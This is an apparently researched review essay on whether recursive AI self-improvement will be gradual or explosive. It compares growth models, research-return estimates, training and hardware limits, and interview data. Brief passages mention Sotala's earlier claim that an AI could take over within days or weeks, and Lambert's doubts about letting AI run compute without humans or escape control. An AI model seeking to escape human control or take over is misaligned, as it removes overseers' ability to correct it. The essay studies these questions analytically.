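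He is least convincing on the history of science, where the slow case has its best evidence. He broadly agrees with Chollet that scientific progress has not sped up in recent decades despite growing effort. He blames this mostly on bureaucracies hindering their own work, a problem he wouldn't expect a single unified mind to have. But he leaves the argument for another occasion, so his reply gives little reason to prefer this explanation to the simpler one, that discoveries have become harder to make.

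### What research on expertise implies for machines

Studies of expertise can support the fast case as well as the slow one. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, uses them to ask how far AI could surpass people and how soon. He thinks experts rely on *mental representations*, learned patterns that let a firefighter or chess player see at once what matters and imagine what will happen next. Machine-learning systems also learn which features of their data matter, so he expects AI to acquire expertise in a broadly similar way. He accepts that AI will need practice and feedback but questions whether these must take long.

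Sotala's first piece of evidence is that people learn at very different speeds. Some child prodigies match adult professionals before adolescence, though they can't have trained for nearly as long. Good working memory seems to help, and human working memory is small enough that a machine could keep track of far more. According to one study of experts he cites, people's mental simulations tend to handle only about three causes and six steps.

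Small advantages in thinking can also bring large gains. In a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best amateur forecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. Sotala doubts that the best forecasters considered vastly more factors than the others, since some of them spent only a few hours a day on many questions. A long-running study of gifted young people found no point at which more ability stopped mattering. About 1% of the general population had earned a patent, compared with 3.8% of the bottom quarter of the study's top 1% in ability, 7.5% of the top quarter, and 19% of a group selected for ability at the one-in-10,000 level. These comparisons are all among humans, so they can't show that the trend continues beyond the human range.

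Sotala argues that AI could improve beyond the human level because human brains are limited for reasons unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be. The birth canal restricts their size, they use a lot of energy, and neurons are slow. It would be a coincidence if additional intelligence stopped being useful at the level where these limits bind. He concedes that the returns may have been diminishing all along but were still worth having for evolution. In that case AI could pass the human level, but each further step could be harder than the last.

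Sotala also thinks that an AI system could get much of its feedback without waiting for real-world results. Serious chess players spend more time studying published games than playing live opponents. They guess the grandmaster's next move, check it and try to work out what they missed. An AI system could do this with huge numbers of games, papers or recorded conversations at once. Sotala considers mathematics and software security suitable for this kind of study, but expects physics to require new experiments. Old records are also excellent for learning what experts already do, but much less useful for finding out whether an untried idea will work.

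His own review of expertise also reports that weather forecasters and test pilots become reliably good at their jobs, while experienced stock brokers and intelligence analysts often judge little better than novices. Forecasters repeat the same task and soon learn the result, whereas analysts face a new situation each time and may never learn whether they were right. AI research has both kinds of task. Researchers can test fairly quickly whether a change makes training cheaper, but it may take years to learn whether a new line of research was worth pursuing, and more speed and memory would not supply that missing feedback.

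Sotala changed his conclusion about speed. In the 2016 preprint, he found no practical lower bound on the time AI would need, and considered it plausible that an AI system could take over within days or weeks. In the conclusion of the manuscript he revised for *Physica Scripta*, he no longer mentions days or weeks, and says the speed depends on how quickly better algorithms and hardware become available. It could be very fast if going beyond human level mainly meant making the same system bigger, and slower if it required new ideas. The evidence on expertise supports this more modest claim better.

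### Why people have not improved themselves without limit

If human-level intelligence is enough for runaway self-improvement, we need to explain why humans haven't achieved it. Proponents of fast improvement answer that people have never had the necessary access to their own minds. A person can learn a better way to study, but she can't enlarge her working memory, undo a change that went wrong, or test a change on a copy of herself first. Yudkowsky attributes the burden of knowledge to the same cause, since brains can't expand or pass on their contents directly.

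AI developers have all of these options, but an AI system doesn't automatically understand itself better than a person does. What a current model has learned lies in a huge set of numbers that neither its developers nor the model can read like a program. To improve itself thoroughly, it would have to design a successor and have it trained. Its advantage over people is that it can test such changes quickly.

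The researcher Max Daniel discussed this advantage in an online exchange. A commenter argued that even if nobody could inspect an advanced AI system's thinking, developers could still adjust its training settings and see what happened. People can in principle adjust human development in comparable ways, but the results take about 20 years to appear. Daniel agreed that the argument depends mainly on feedback time, and that training and testing an AI system will probably be faster than judging an education reform or a genetic change.

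Even if AI training is slow, developers can test changes far more often than education reformers can. A century allows five rounds of trial and correction if each education reform takes 20 years to judge, and 400 if each training run takes three months. Developers can also start several variants from identical copies, so they can see the effect of a change without the differences between pupils that complicate every school experiment. Slow improvement in education is therefore weak evidence about how fast AI will improve.

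Daniel cautioned that other differences might offset the speed advantage, for example if an AI system's thinking were even harder to interpret than a person's. He also thought some abilities may depend on slow feedback from the real world, if skills learned in simulation don't transfer well. A developer can test a system on withheld data in hours, but that measures only its performance on the test. If the aim is a system that makes better decisions about year-long research projects, 400 quick rounds may mostly improve abilities that are quick to measure.

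### A learning algorithm like the brain's

Some arguments for a fast transition don't rely on AI systems redesigning themselves over many generations. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) starts from a scenario that was common in earlier discussions of AI risk. In that scenario, a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in days, weeks or perhaps months. Many AI safety researchers now consider this extremely unlikely or already refuted, but Byrnes's view is much closer to it than most of theirs.

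Byrnes's claim concerns AI that learns roughly as the human brain does, which nobody has built yet. Large language models begin by imitating vast amounts of human writing, so even their early versions produce useful text. He expects a brain-like system to resemble AlphaZero, a game-playing program related to AlphaGo Zero, which begins knowing nothing and works everything out for itself. He argues that it takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to make it strongly superhuman.

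Byrnes guesses that only zero to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive version from superintelligence. He reasons that a brain has many essential parts and that a system missing some of them wouldn't be impressive, so the work would be nearly finished by the time anyone noticed. Thirty person-years of research would take 30 people a year, or 300 people a little over a month if they could divide the work perfectly, which researchers can't. The estimate covers only research labour, so training runs would add time.

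A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objected that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. Programs that borrowed human heuristics or imitated human play also got fairly close to human level without AlphaZero's method. Developers of a brain-like system would have the same incentive to add imitation and get something useful early, even if the brain doesn't work that way. A weaker version would then appear sooner, and the jump Byrnes expects would become a series of smaller steps. He may still be right about the underlying algorithm, but progress in language models can't confirm or refute a prediction about a different kind of system. Childhood offers only loose support, because it shows a brain-like learner reaching human level and stopping there.

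Even some people who expect recursive self-improvement soon expect slower progress for AI that people and machines develop together. In the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, a LessWrong commenter expected each of the first few generations to take a few months and to be less than twice as good as the one before. The commenter's central estimate was a roughly 100-fold improvement over 6 to 12 months, after which progress would have to wait for new hardware. If every generation were less than twice as good as the last, a 100-fold gain would take at least seven generations, or at least 21 months at three months each. The estimate therefore requires later generations to arrive much faster than the first ones or bring much larger gains.

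## The case that AI will keep improving itself gradually

Some researchers accept that AI has begun to improve itself but still expect progress to stay gradual. They base this on how companies build AI systems rather than on the analogy with human learning. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though it adds that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor. These researchers can accept both claims, but they doubt that each improvement will make the next one arrive sooner.

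### Losses at every turn of the loop

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert made this argument in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He says a runaway loop must be closed, so that models can keep producing better models; it must amplify itself, so that each new model brings a bigger improvement than the last; and it must keep running without losing efficiency. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three conditions, and thinks that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect. Linear growth would mean an *r* of 0.5 in the simple growth model, but Lambert doesn't say which measure of progress he means, so his forecast doesn't imply a definite value of *r*.

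Lambert's first friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents can already run experiments to lower a model's *test loss*, its average prediction error on data it has not seen, but people don't always find a model with a lower loss more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which takes different skills from improving a single score. In post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty is in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without making the model worse at something else.

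Lambert also recalls AutoML, a field that tried to automate the search for better network designs and settings. It generated a lot of excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but never changed his job. This is a weak precedent because AutoML mostly searched among options people had laid out, whereas an agent can write new code. Lambert expects language models to achieve more than AutoML did, but not enough to replace top researchers any time soon.

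The second friction is that adding more agents brings less and less. Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer architecture. If a share *p* of a job can be split among *n* workers and the rest must be done in sequence, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *n*)

Suppose agents can divide up 90% of a research project. Ten agents make it 5.3 times as fast and 100 agents make it 9.2 times as fast, but even 10,000 agents can't quite make it 10 times as fast, because the remaining tenth takes nearly all the time. Lambert thinks the part that can't be divided is the intuition of the best few researchers and the time needed to run experiments. A researcher gains a great deal from directing three or four agents. Some people can make use of 30 or 40, but few could come up with 300 or 400 tasks a day. He expects AI managers to run into the same problem. Copies of similar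 models also tend to propose similar solutions.

But *p* can change. If AI took over most of the supervision and *p* rose from 90% to 99%, the maximum speed-up would rise from 10 times to 100 times. Amdahl's law gives the limit for one way of organising research, and a better AI system might make another way possible.

This friction looks less severe than it did when Lambert published the essay in March 2026. In September OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem together in a few days. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* (2026) reports that the company now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for messaging one another. The article expects large teams to get substantially more done, "at least up to a point", but warns that they may be prone to groupthink, which is close to Lambert's worry about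 similar models. Mathematics also suits large teams unusually well, because a proof can be checked without waiting for a training run.

Lambert's third friction is organisational. AI companies have to raise money and decide which projects get computing power, and he thinks people will keep making those decisions. He thinks this affects the rate of improvement only slightly. It matters more to people who fear that AI will escape human control, because he doubts that a company would let AI alone manage billions of dollars' worth of research computing.

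Lambert sees two eras of automation under way. In the first, AI takes over engineering, so researchers can run more experiments. In the second, it takes over basic research, such as choosing a model's design and settings. A third era would require AI to make more novel discoveries, comparable to the step from ordinary language models to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Lambert sees no simple way to scale up to that. It would be strong evidence against his view if AI systems found the next such paradigm largely by themselves, or if research teams' output kept rising as they grew from dozens of agents to thousands without more human direction.

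*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes a similar distinction and considers the reply that self-improvement may itself be the way out of a paradigm with diminishing returns. Its author expects something like this to happen in the coming decade, but at first through researchers working with increasingly capable agents.

Lambert also observes that "the bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential". A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts exponential and later levels off. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) objects that this doesn't tell anyone when a trend will level off. Official forecasters predicted year after year that the growth of solar power was about to level off, but it continued. Early in 2026 a team from Wharton fitted curves to a chart of AI capabilities and predicted a slowdown, but the next model released didn't follow their curve. Airspeed records eventually levelled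 off at about 3,500 km/h, after three or four generations of engine technology. To predict such a limit, a forecaster has to understand the process that produces the trend. Lambert attempts this with his frictions, so his case depends on them and not on the shape of the curve.

### Newman and Davidson's model

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, had made a similar argument in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023), when AI did far less of the work. He accepted that AI progress might accelerate for a while, but thought the feedback loop probably wouldn't be explosive and "could easily peter out".

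In the discussion that followed, Newman compared his view with a model by Tom Davidson, a co-author of several of the Forethought reports. Davidson's model estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. His median estimate was 2.9 years, with an 80% chance that it would take between 0.8 and 12.5 years. He thought it about 65% likely that better software alone would then produce faster and faster doublings, and guessed that this would improve software a hundredfold to a thousandfold before it faded. Newman accepted Davidson's condition that *r* must exceed 1. He mainly disagreed with people who treated an explosion as certain, which Davidson did not.

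Newman still expected a slower transition than Davidson did, largely because of what the model left out. The model assumed that people would move to other research as soon as AI took over their tasks. But the remaining tasks might be the most sophisticated ones, which only senior researchers could do. Researchers who gave up routine work might also lose touch with the details and gradually get worse at the rest. Companies would have to keep reorganising and tightening security as AI became more important. Newman also thought that human data would become less useful when AI was near human level, although Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a data shortage would slow an acceleration without stopping it.

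A commenter who worked at OpenAI agreed about many of the delays but expected them to hold back the wider economy more than AI research. The commenter guessed that colleagues with access to an AI system that matched their abilities and worked 100 times faster would do research about 10 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, that guess implies that about 9% of their work can't be sped up at all. The commenter expected the main delay to come from people deliberately going slower than they could, through caution or bureaucracy.

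Newman gave no estimate of speed, which makes his view hard to test. But his argument about senior researchers implies that as AI takes over routine tasks, unfinished work should pile up for the people whose judgement it can't replace. He would be wrong about the transition if research sped up roughly in proportion to the share of tasks automated, with no such pile-up. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code suggests that companies can adopt AI quickly, but it doesn't show whether research decisions have kept pace.

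### Twenty years of waiting for hardware

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the way AI learns could delay takeoff, the start of an explosive improvement in software. Its author expects AI to automate the building of its own successors by 2028–2032, but thinks progress could stay fairly slow until the 2040s.

A language model can generate text 100 to 1,000 times as fast as a person, but it gains deep new skills only when its developers train the next model. To teach it an unfamiliar kind of work, somebody has to create practice tasks and automatic graders and then run the training. AI can take over all the human work, but each round still takes weeks or months because computation takes up most of the time. Smaller models would train faster, but the author doubts they would be capable enough to run the process.

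Rounds of self-improvement could get shorter if computing power kept growing as it did from 2022 to 2027. The author expects that growth to weaken from about 2028, when the industry will struggle to increase yearly chip production much further. Around 2032, the retirement of old chips will start to offset the new ones. The tightest limit is the supply of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest features on chips.

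Industrial growth eventually speeds up AI progress. AI that can learn any job, even slowly, makes robots useful for general work. Those robots then build more robots, along with chip factories and data centres.

| Stage | Time after the previous stage | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates the building of its next model | | 2028–2032 |
| Robots become useful for general work | 2–3 years | 2030–2034 |
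| Robot-run industry can support as much new computing capacity as human industry | 3–5 years | 2034–2039 |
| That industry can support 1,000 times as much | about 10 years | 2044–2050 |

The last step takes ten years, assuming the robot-run industry doubles every year, since ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. This step takes up more than half of the total time, so the total is sensitive to the doubling time. The step would take five years if the industry doubled every six months and twenty if it doubled every two years.

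However, the scenario depends mainly on another assumption, that nobody invents a better way for AI to learn in the meantime. The most important invention would be efficient *online learning*, in which a system gains lasting skills while it works, as a person does. AI would then no longer have to wait for the next training run, and the hardware of the early 2030s would be more than enough for a takeoff. The author thinks that slow-learning AI would have no great advantage over people in discovering how to do this, even though it reasons much faster. This is the most doubtful step, because a system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could explore far more ideas between training runs, even if it never got better at exploring them.

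The author treats the twenty years as an upper bound and gives a 50% chance of takeoff by 2032. A commenter thought it implausible that the field would go so long without new ideas. The author replied only that this was "not too unlikely", and noted that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, took more than 60 years to invent. The commenter answered that earlier computers couldn't have run a useful transformer. Another objection was that other chipmakers would make up for a shortage at the leading manufacturer. The author replied that transistors hardly shrink any more, so the number of lithography machines limits every chipmaker.

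Having 1,000 times as much computing power might not shorten the wait for training as much as the scenario supposes. Dividing a three-month training cycle by 1,000 would leave about two hours, but some training steps have to happen in sequence, and more chips don't shorten those. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that a minimum cycle length would rule out growth towards infinity in a finite time.

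There would be no reason for the wait if a model could gain deep skills from its daily work without retraining. The case for a wait would also weaken if computing power kept growing exponentially well beyond 2032, because the robots would then be unnecessary. The claimed upper bound could prove too low if robot-run industry took much longer than a year to double.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

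The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the current loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He expects very rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology, but sees no evidence of a sudden explosion. In a follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he calls the estimate a "tentative calibration" and says it covers only software.

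Naam estimates that the loop's present strength is between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 is just enough for the loop to sustain itself. If the whole shortfall came from the returns to research, *r* would be 0.1 to 0.2, compared with Forethought's range of about 0.5 to 2. In the simple growth model, with fixed hardware and AI doing all the research, if the first doubling of software quality took 12 months, the second would take 16 years at *r* = 0.2 and 512 years at *r* = 0.1. Actual progress could be much faster, because new chips, money and human researchers all contribute from outside this loop.

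Naam relies partly on figures from *Research acceleration*, a report OpenAI published in September 2026. Simon Willison writes on his weblog that the report includes details of how OpenAI's research staff use coding agents. Naam concludes from it that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than would be expected from their scores on coding benchmarks. He also points out that OpenAI ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher, although it used 124 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per researcher.

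Those two numbers imply a very weak relationship. If experiments grow as a power of tokens, the exponent is

log 1.6 ÷ log 124 ≈ 0.10

At that rate, doubling the number of experiments would take more than 1,000 times as many tokens. This exponent describes only one step in the loop. Naam's estimate of the loop's overall strength is a separate number, though similar in size.

The result depends heavily on which input and output are compared. If tokens are the input and experiments are the output, AI looks almost useless. If human labour is the input, each researcher ran 60% more experiments in the same data. If output had risen eightfold, as code per engineer did at Anthropic, the exponent would be 0.43. None of these measures is clearly the right one. Tokens are cheap, so researchers may use them freely on work of little value. Lines of code are a poor measure of ideas. The number of experiments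 depends on the available chips as well as on the agents, and it doesn't measure whether researchers now choose better experiments.

The scale used for AI capability creates the same problem. Naam describes a case in which each further five points on a test might require ten times as much computing power. He calls such returns logarithmic and considers them weaker than any power law. But if every five points also doubled the length of the tasks AI could complete, task length would grow as computing power raised to the power of 0.3. If every five points made tasks ten times as long, the exponent would be 1, and there would be no diminishing returns. The test scores would be the same in both cases. To find out how strong the loop is, researchers need to know how much a given improvement in AI speeds up the next one, and neither tokens nor test points measure that directly. Naam agrees that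 better data are needed. The objection makes his factor of five to ten very uncertain, but it is not evidence that the loop is strong.

Naam's follow-up, on large numbers of agents, supports Lambert's second friction. He thinks more agents help to solve many problems faster but do much less to solve harder ones. OpenAI's mathematical result came from around 10,000 agents running for 88 hours, or about a century of agent time. Naam points out that we know from this only how many agents ran, not how much each additional one contributed. He says the clearest experiments with larger teams show logarithmic returns or worse. By contrast, a 2026 paper he cites by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

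Naam argues that logarithmic returns can't sustain a runaway loop if each doubling of software efficiency requires a fixed percentage more research than the last. That is right in the long run, but whether progress speeds up at first depends on the percentage. Suppose a workforce of AI researchers produces 10 units of research a month, and every doubling of its size adds one more unit. If each doubling of software efficiency needs 20% more research than the one before, the doublings take longer and longer from the start. If each needs only 5% more, they get shorter until software is about 1,000 times better, then lengthen. In that case, if the first doubling took 12 months, no later one would take less than about 10 months, so the acceleration would be mild.

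Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who also conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They find that progress has accelerated but that each unit of it takes more resources than the last, whereas Naam saw no sign of acceleration. Smith doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, because AI would become superhuman in most domains within a few years even at the current steady rate. So even if the feedback loop is weak, AI could still pass through the range of human ability quickly, as long as companies keep adding chips and money.

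Naam's estimate would be in doubt if AI progress kept speeding up while computing power and staff stayed roughly constant, or if larger teams of agents produced proportionally more new ideas for improving AI. Faster progress alone would not be enough to cast doubt on it. After Naam's September essay, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before late 2025, according to *Iron Makes Iron* (2026). Sceptics reply that the company's spending on computing power has been growing even faster.

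## The case that self-improvement will speed up

Naam measured a loop in which people still do most of the research. People who expect acceleration can accept that this loop is weak, because they expect it to strengthen as AI takes over the research. While people choose the experiments and check the results, a better AI system speeds up only part of the work. Once AI does all of it, every gain in software adds directly to the research workforce. On this view, the gradual phase is temporary, and its slowness is weak evidence about the pace of what follows.

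The workforce could also grow abruptly, because training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the chips needed for training could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, and within a few years many millions. Software efficiency was then doubling about every six months, and Forethought guessed that so many extra researchers might cut this to a month or two. It also explained why the growth might be gradual. If the first system able to do all the research needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. The workforce would then grow as running costs fell.

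### Estimating the returns to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's Forethought report argues that we can estimate *r* before AI does all the research. People have been improving AI software for years, so we can compare how fast it improved with how fast the research effort grew.

The evidence they consider most relevant comes from image recognition. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch used the number of researchers in the field as its measure of effort and arrived at a median *r* of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also give rougher figures for other areas:

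| Area | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a standard optimisation method) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data needed for learning by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the weakest because it relies on job and degree counts, which are a crude measure of research on algorithms. The typical algorithm became 28% more efficient per year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% per year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 4.

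Eth and Davidson then adjust the figures upwards. Better training methods multiply the benefit of other improvements, such as fine-tuning a finished model or giving it tools, and they think this could raise *r* by up to a factor of two. New abilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss, could plausibly double it again. Their best guess for *r* is therefore between 1 and 4. But these adjustments are judgements, and without them the image-recognition estimate is close enough to 1 that a modest error would reverse the conclusion.

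If *r* = 3 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, so software becomes 32 times better in about ten weeks. If *r* = 0.7, a similar gain takes nearly a year.

### Did researchers or chips produce the progress?

All these estimates come from periods in which computing power was growing along with the number of researchers. This is the weakest point in the case for acceleration, because the forecast assumes that AI labour grows enormously while the stock of chips stays fixed. Some of the progress counted as the work of researchers may have come from having more chips for experiments.

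Whether the loop accelerates can depend on how much of past progress came from labour and how much from compute. Suppose software quality doubled four times while the number of researchers doubled twice and experiment compute doubled six times. If researchers account for all the progress, *r* is 4 ÷ 2 = 2, and the loop will accelerate. Now suppose labour and compute matter equally, so that doubling only one of them counts as half a doubling of research effort. Effort then doubled (2 + 6) ÷ 2 = 4 times, once for each doubling of quality. But on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the AI workforce produces only half a doubling of effort, and so half a doubling of quality. In that case *r* for the loop is 0.5, and progress will slow down. If labour mattered four times as much as compute, the same history would give an *r* of about 1.14, just enough for acceleration.

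Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. This helps, but it also means that past research effort grew more than the example with equal weights first counted. In that example, four doublings of efficiency would have added to the six doublings of compute, so researchers could run experiments as if compute had doubled ten times. Effort then doubled six times instead of four, and *r* for the loop is 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67, which is higher than 0.5 but still below the threshold. The reply fails if researchers have to test new ideas on models that use as much computing power as the largest ones, because a fixed stock of chips can run only so many of those tests.

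Another reply is that researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Abundant AI labour could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop unpromising runs early, and work on tools and prompts, which needs few chips. Eth and Davidson concede, though, that each increase in computing power may have made new easy ideas available, since nobody had previously looked for algorithms at that scale. This would stop if the hardware stayed fixed, so their range for fixed hardware, 0.5 to 2, is lower and leaves open whether progress would speed up.

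The underlying question is how well thinking can replace experiments. If it can't replace them at all, extra AI researchers are useless once every chip is busy, but if it replaces them easily, the original estimates may be about right. These cases are hard to tell apart using past data, because labour and compute grew together. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* similarly concludes that existing evidence doesn't separate how much AI adds to research productivity from how quickly research gets harder. A more direct test would be to give some research teams much more AI labour but no extra chips, and compare their results with those of other teams.

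More data of the usual kind might not resolve the disagreement. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds no expert consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. It warns that the two sides may interpret the same new evidence differently because they make different assumptions about how AI research works.

### If every new model takes months to train

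Even with enough chips for experiments, training each new model might delay the loop. Efficiency gains could shorten training runs, as in Forethought's example. Eth and Davidson add that some improvements don't need a long training run. Developers can give an existing model better tools, fine-tune it briefly or modify parts of it.

Eth and Davidson also note that developers currently set the length of training runs by weighing the price of chips against the advantage of finishing sooner. If progress were so fast that a model became obsolete within weeks, developers would favour much shorter runs. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one, but they accept that every way around long runs might fail.

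*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, examines what this delay does to the mathematics. Ord begins with models in which AI improves continuously. The rate of improvement is some function *f*(*A*) of the current capability *A*, and the choice of function determines the kind of growth:

| Rate of improvement *f*(*A*) | Growth of *A* | Time for each doubling |
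|---|---|---|
| Constant | Linear | Gets longer |
| √*A* | Quadratic | Gets longer |
| *A* | Exponential | Stays the same |
| *A* log *A* | Doubly exponential | Gets shorter |
| *A*² | Reaches infinity at a finite date | Gets shorter |

Growth is faster than exponential if *f*(*A*) ÷ *A* keeps rising without limit. Reaching infinity at a finite date, which Ord calls singular growth, requires more. A small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A* ÷ *f*(*A*), so the total time needed to pass every finite level is

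∫ d*A* ÷ *f*(*A*), from the starting level to infinity

If *f*(*A*) is *A*² and *A* starts at 1, this integral equals 1, so capability becomes infinite after one unit of time. If *f*(*A*) is *A* log *A*, the integral is infinite, so capability remains finite at every date even though each doubling takes less time than the last. The usual economic models exclude this intermediate case because in them *f*(*A*) is always a power of *A*.

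The intermediate case matters much more once we account for AI improving in steps. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the *generation time*. Singular growth then requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period. The gains per generation can stay constant or even shrink, as long as their total has no limit.

Ord uses an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In it, AI takes over the work of doubling computer speeds, which has been taking two years. The faster computers also run the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. By contrast, a loop that always takes six months but squares capability each time would go from 10 to 10,000,000,000,000,000 in two years but never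 reach infinity.

Long training runs are therefore a good reason to doubt singular growth, but not to expect slow progress. Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero, so he finds it much more plausible that growth will be faster than exponential but never singular. In the explosion he describes, AI first improves exponentially at the speed of human research. The growth rate then rises as AI takes over the research and the cycles get shorter. When they can't get any shorter, progress may settle into a much faster exponential, which eventually levels off.

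Of these kinds of growth, only linear and quadratic growth are slow in the sense that the gains fade, and even they can bring rapid change. Ord points out that AI could speed up research tenfold without changing the shape of the curve. Society would then have to deal with a decade of progress every year, even if that progress was linear.

The shape of the growth curve also depends on the scale, as it did with Naam's test scores. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the logarithmic Elo rating scale, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A short run of data also can't show where the process will end. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but would never reach a singularity. Measuring whether a 1% improvement currently raises the rate of progress by more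 than 1% is useful, but can't establish what will happen much later. Ord also suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times.

### A threshold that may lie below or above human level

The computer scientist Mikhail Burtsev, who wrote *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks what happens to a small extra improvement in AI. It helps researchers to make further improvements, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. Burtsev compares these two effects with the ratio

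*R*~AI~ = *χa* ÷ *σ*

Here *a* is how much research productivity could rise with better AI, *χ* is the share of this gain that remains after testing, training and deployment, and *σ* is how quickly research gets harder. An extra improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle if the ratio is above 1, and a smaller one if it is below 1.

In the simple growth model, where AI does all the research on fixed hardware, this ratio equals *r*. A 1% rise in software quality adds 1% to research effort but makes further improvement 1/*r* per cent harder. Before full automation, the ratio is lower because less of the gain feeds back into research. Suppose *r* is 2, but a 1% improvement in AI adds only 0.4% to research effort because people still do most of the work. The ratio is then 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the gains fade. If further automation raises the 0.4% to 0.6%, the ratio becomes 1.2 and the gains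 grow. Gradual improvement could therefore start to accelerate without any sudden jump in AI's abilities.

This calculation doesn't include human-level ability, so when AI reaches that level is a poor guide to when, or whether, self-improvement will accelerate. AI could start an acceleration while still worse than a good researcher, if it did enough of the routine work and easy improvements were plentiful. It could also match the best researchers without starting one, if most of its ideas failed in testing.

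The time between making an improvement and using it in research limits how quickly the gains can grow. In Burtsev's model, the effect of an extra improvement grows by at most a factor of *R*~AI~ per delay. If *R*~AI~ is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the effect grows by at most a factor of 2.25 in a year. If the delay is two years, it grows by at most 22% a year. A loop with *R*~AI~ above 1 could therefore still look like ordinary progress. Extra chips and staff can also make progress fast without raising *R*~AI~ above 1.

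Burtsev simulates several cases with a delay of six months and research that gets harder as AI approaches a fixed ceiling. He sets the model so that human-level AI would arrive after 24 years without any feedback, and chooses the strength of the feedback to illustrate different outcomes. The results are not forecasts. The highest ratio in each case below follows from his formula:

| Feedback | Highest ratio | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superhuman AI |
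|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Very weak | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Just strong enough | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Strong | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Very strong | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the middle case, the ratio rises above 1 only briefly and falls back well before AI reaches human level. Even so, the later step to superhuman AI takes about 12 years instead of 72. A temporary acceleration can have a lasting effect because AI keeps the abilities it gained. Burtsev also expects the ceiling to move when researchers find a new approach, so there could be several bursts of acceleration with slower periods between them.

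Looking at one laboratory may not be enough to detect the threshold. Suppose three laboratories each have an internal ratio of 0.8, and each gains 0.15 from improvements at each of the other two. No laboratory could sustain acceleration alone, but together they have a ratio of 0.8 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 1.1. In Burtsev's simulations of competing developers, an open network of this kind went from human-level to superhuman AI faster than laboratories that shared little, although its developers put less effort into research.

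### What AI researchers think

These models depend on numbers that nobody has measured well, so it helps to know what people who build AI systems expect. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven were current or former researchers at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

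Seventeen of the people interviewed described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over AI research. Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought incremental improvements would be enough to follow this path, whereas academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Only two people clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned limited computing power and five mentioned data.

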